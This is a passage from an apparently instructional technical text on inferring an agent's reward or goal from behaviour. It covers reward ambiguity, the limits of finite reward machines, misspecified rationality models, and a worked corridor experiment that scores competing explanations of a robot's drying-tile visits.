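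A reward can change in two ways without changing the agent's behavior. One is potential shaping, which adds γφ(u′) − φ(u), as described earlier for reward machines. The other moves reward among the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's expected reward the same. Suppose an action takes the robot to the intended tile with probability 31/32 and off course with probability 1/32. A penalty of 32 for going off course and a penalty of 1 whichever outcome occurs both reduce the expected reward by 1, so they lead to the same behavior. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that rewards for situations the agent never enters can also vary.

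This ambiguity is mostly harmless in the environment where the investigator observed the agent, because all of these rewards rank policies the same way there. They may rank policies differently in another environment. For example, if the robot goes off course half the time, the first penalty averages 16 per action, while the second still averages 1.

Changing the discount factor has a similar effect. The rewards added in the shaped machine from earlier (−0.99 for getting wet, 0.01 for each further wet step and 1 for drying off) cancel only at the original discount factor of 0.99. If someone uses the same machine to train a new robot with a discount factor of 0.9, the robot loses 0.37 overall when it dries off five steps after getting wet. It may then avoid water, which the original robot had no reason to do.

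Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version of this result. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, with a distance of 0 when both rank all policies the same way. For any observed policy and any change in the transition probabilities, there are two rewards that explain the policy equally well but are at distance 1 after the change. The same holds for any change in the discount factor, as long as actions affect what happens.

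This worst-case result does not imply that a typical inferred reward will fail. It also allows rewards of any form, while a reward machine that gives rewards by label is more restricted. For example, it can't penalize going off course unless the off-course tiles have a different label from the tiles on the course. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the rewards might avoid some of their negative results, but the restricted set has to contain the true reward.

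Observing the agent in several environments reduces the ambiguity directly. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, study rewards that are weighted sums of features, such as lava contact or distance to the goal. If a person or agent prefers path ξ to path ξ′, the weights w must satisfy

w · (Φ(ξ) − Φ(ξ′)) ≥ 0,

where Φ adds up the discounted features along a path. If no two possible paths on a map differ in lava contact, the lava entry of every such difference is zero. The weight on lava can then be anything, however much data the investigator collects.

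Their algorithm selects the maps that add the most new constraints, then selects examples within those maps. In each of ten runs, they generated 50 grids and held out ten for testing. They measured regret, which is the reward lost by acting on the learned reward instead of the true one. Regret on the held-out grids was zero or close to zero with the algorithm, and higher with the same number of examples chosen at random. The algorithm also drew its examples from fewer grids, an average of 4.9 compared with 6.2. It is designed for a teacher who already knows the goal, so an investigator can't use it as is. But the result supports trying a few well-chosen maps before collecting more runs on the same one.

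### When the language cannot express the goal

Suppose a robot can recharge only after visiting the drying tile once for each water tile it has touched. It must keep track of how many visits remain, and a finite machine cannot store an unlimited count. A search will still return a machine that fits all histories up to a given length.

The investigator can recognize this problem because the smallest machine keeps growing. Suppose the robot's choice on tile P shows only whether it still owes a visit. To tell a robot that owes three visits from one that owes two, the investigator lets both visit the drying tile twice and then looks at their choices on P. The robot that owed three still goes north to dry off, and the other goes east to the charger. The longer of these histories has six labels: three *water*, two *drying* and one *other*. The table shows how many nodes the search needs, ignoring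 plain tiles along the way.

| Longest history | Nodes needed for the drying rule | Nodes needed for one visit per water tile |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 10 | 2 | 6 |
| 20 | 2 | 11 |

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues leave richer machines for future work, including push-down automata, which can count because they have an unlimited stack. Until methods for inferring such machines exist, the investigator can report the finite machine and the longest history on which it has been correct.

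In other cases, switching to another available language is enough. A DFA with two nodes can express "Recharge only after an even number of visits to the drying tile", but no LTLf formula can. A formula search can fit histories with up to four visits by listing the permitted cases, but it needs a longer list to fit histories with up to six visits. If the best formula keeps growing while the smallest automaton stays at two nodes, the investigator should use the automaton.

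The running total that a risk-averse agent has to track can also grow without limit. Suppose the agent values a total of n coins at √n and can take either one coin for certain or a 50% chance of three. If it has no coins, the certain coin gives an expected value of 1 and the gamble 0.87, so it takes the coin. If it already has one, the certain coin gives 1.41 and the gamble 1.50, so it gambles. Other gambles change its choice at other totals, so a machine needs a separate node for each total. This problem doesn't arise for a goal that an agent either achieves or fails to achieve, because only the probability of success matters.

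False distinguishing pairs can also make the smallest machine grow, especially with longer histories, which have fewer visits behind each comparison. To check whether noise or counting caused the growth, an analyst can collect new visits for the pairs that forced the latest node and test them again. With a 5% threshold, at most about one false pair in 20 should pass again, while most true pairs should pass if there are enough visits. The analyst can also add more runs while keeping the history length fixed. Nodes caused by noise tend to disappear as the estimates improve, but nodes caused by counting remain. Counting also produces a regular chain of nodes, each representing one more visit that the agent still has to make.

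Replication only rules out chance. Pairs caused by a missing event label or an incomplete state will replicate every time, so the investigator should check for both causes before concluding that the language cannot express the goal.

### When the model of the agent is wrong

A robot may visit the drying tile for reasons unrelated to a drying rule. It may not know that a direct route exists, or it may have a habit of turning north after crossing water. It may also end up there because it plans only a few steps ahead and the charger is farther away than that. A model that assumes competent planning will attribute all of these visits to the robot's preferences.

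In two 2024 papers, Skalse and Abate examine how much error such a model can tolerate. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* studies errors of different sizes, and the longer paper gives exact conditions. Both assume that the investigator sees the agent's full policy. In the Boltzmann model in the table, the odds of an action grow exponentially with its value.

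| Error in the model | Effect on the inferred reward |
|---|---|
| Wrong rationality coefficient | Ranking of policies stays correct |
| Unexpected noise, but the best action is still the most likely | The Boltzmann model still finds the right optimal policies |
| Slightly wrong discount factor or transition probabilities | Error can be large |
| Slightly wrong action probabilities | Error can be close to the maximum |
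| Assuming perfect optimality when the agent is imperfect | No guarantee |

The first row is consistent with the earlier finding that the rationality coefficient θ strongly affects the evidence for the drying rule. If the robot takes the detour 27% of the time, the log-odds are −1. This implies that the detour is worse by 0.1 if θ = 10 and by 0.2 if θ = 5, so the direct route ranks higher in both cases. But an investigator who compares specifications with fixed values for success and failure can select the wrong one from a few demonstrations if θ is wrong.

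The result about action probabilities is easiest to understand for weak preferences. An agent that slightly likes the drying tile and one that slightly dislikes it both act almost at random, so a tiny measurement error can reverse the inferred preference. A robot that takes the detour 90% of the time when wet and 10% when dry has much stronger preferences. Skalse and Abate also cite experiments by Chan and others in which wrong models of the agent led to large errors in the inferred reward, but better models reduced those errors.

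Inferring an agent's goal and its mistakes together and keeping the simplest explanation is not enough to tell them apart, as Armstrong and Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). A robot that wants to recharge and always chooses the best action behaves exactly like one that wants to avoid recharging and always chooses the worst. The two descriptions are about equally long, so simplicity can't rule out the absurd one. Separating goals from mistakes requires an assumption or evidence from outside the original record.

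Experiments can supply such evidence. If the robot may not know about the direct route, the investigator can lead it along that route while it is dry, then repeat the test while it is wet. As before, moving the drying tile tests for a habit. The investigator can test for a planning limit by shortening the routes without changing which tiles they cross. A robot that chooses badly only on long routes probably has trouble planning, especially if it makes similar mistakes on tasks whose goal is known. Even after these tests, the investigator could still mistake a false belief about the charger for a rule.

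### A layout on which the candidates disagree

Suppose that on the original map, wet robots had touched only one water tile and never got wet again after drying off. Three goals then predict the same behavior:

- **The drying rule:** dry off after the latest contact with water before recharging.
- **Dry off once:** after the first contact with water, one visit to the drying tile is enough for the rest of the episode.
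- **One visit per water tile:** dry off as many times as the robot has touched water.

The data from that map cannot change the relative probabilities of these goals, so if their prior probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, their posterior probabilities are the same. An investigator who reported only the drying rule would hide a 30% chance that a robot that gets wet again will not dry off. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) similarly keeps the whole set of rewards that fit several imperfect demonstrators, and shows that this set can only shrink as data arrive.

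A new layout can distinguish the three goals. Two walled corridors lead to the same junction. One takes the robot over *water, drying, water* and the other over *water, water, drying*. The robot has no choice inside the corridors, so only its turn at the junction is evidence of its goal. The charger is east of the junction. The southern route to it passes another drying tile, while the northern route is equally long but passes only plain tiles.

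The drying rule predicts that the robot will go south after *water, drying, water* and usually east after *water, water, drying*. "Dry off once" predicts mostly east in both cases, and "one visit per water tile" predicts south in both. Each goal makes a different pair of predictions.

The investigator should also score two explanations without a history-dependent goal. One is a Markov reward, in this case the bonus for the drying tile that made the direct route and the detour equally attractive on the original map. If this reward predicts the robot's behavior as well as the drying rule does, the evidence for memory is weak. The other is a model that copies the robot's moves without giving it a goal, in this case "go north after water". *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) points out that models of behavior without intentions do not transfer to new environments. A copying model may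 fit the robot's behavior on the original map better than any goal does, so the investigator has to compare the explanations on the new layout.

As before, assume a rationality coefficient of 10 and success probabilities of 0.95 for the direct route and 0.85 for the two longer routes. Assume also that 5% of the robot's choices are random. Suppose the robot makes ten runs through each corridor. After *water, drying, water*, it goes south nine times and east once. After *water, water, drying*, it goes east six times, south twice and north twice. The table gives the most likely choice under each explanation and the log-likelihood of all 20 choices, where a higher value means a better fit.

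| Explanation | After *water, drying, water* | After *water, water, drying* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drying rule | South (97%) | East (56%) | −13.9 |
| Markov reward | East or south (42% each) | East or south (42% each) | −19.3 |
| Random choices | Any (33% each) | Any (33% each) | −22.0 |
| Dry off once | East (56%) | East (56%) | −23.8 |
| One visit per water tile | South (97%) | South (97%) | −37.1 |
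| Copying earlier moves | North (87%) | East (87%) | −52.4 |

The drying rule predicts best, beating the Markov reward by 5.4 nats, a likelihood ratio of about 220 to 1. "Dry off once" does worse than random choice because it predicts few turns south after the second contact with water.

Allowing for random mistakes keeps a single choice from counting too heavily as evidence. After *water, water, drying*, a turn to the east breaks the rule of one visit per water tile. Without the 5% allowance, one such turn would favor the drying rule over the one-visit rule by about 2,800 to 1. With it, the ratio is 33 to 1, which is more sensible when the agent's error rate is unknown.

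The investigator should add runs in which the robot reaches the junction over dry ground. All three goals predict that it will usually go east, so if it doesn't, it may be unable to navigate the new layout. The investigator should also check that the best-scoring goal predicts the robot's choices well, because a goal can outscore the others and still fit badly. The drying rule predicted that the robot would make the more likely choice 97% of the time in one set of ten runs and 56% in the other. The robot did so 90% and 60% of the time, and differences this small could easily be due to chance. If the best candidate had predicted no better than random choice, the right goal would probably be missing from the list.
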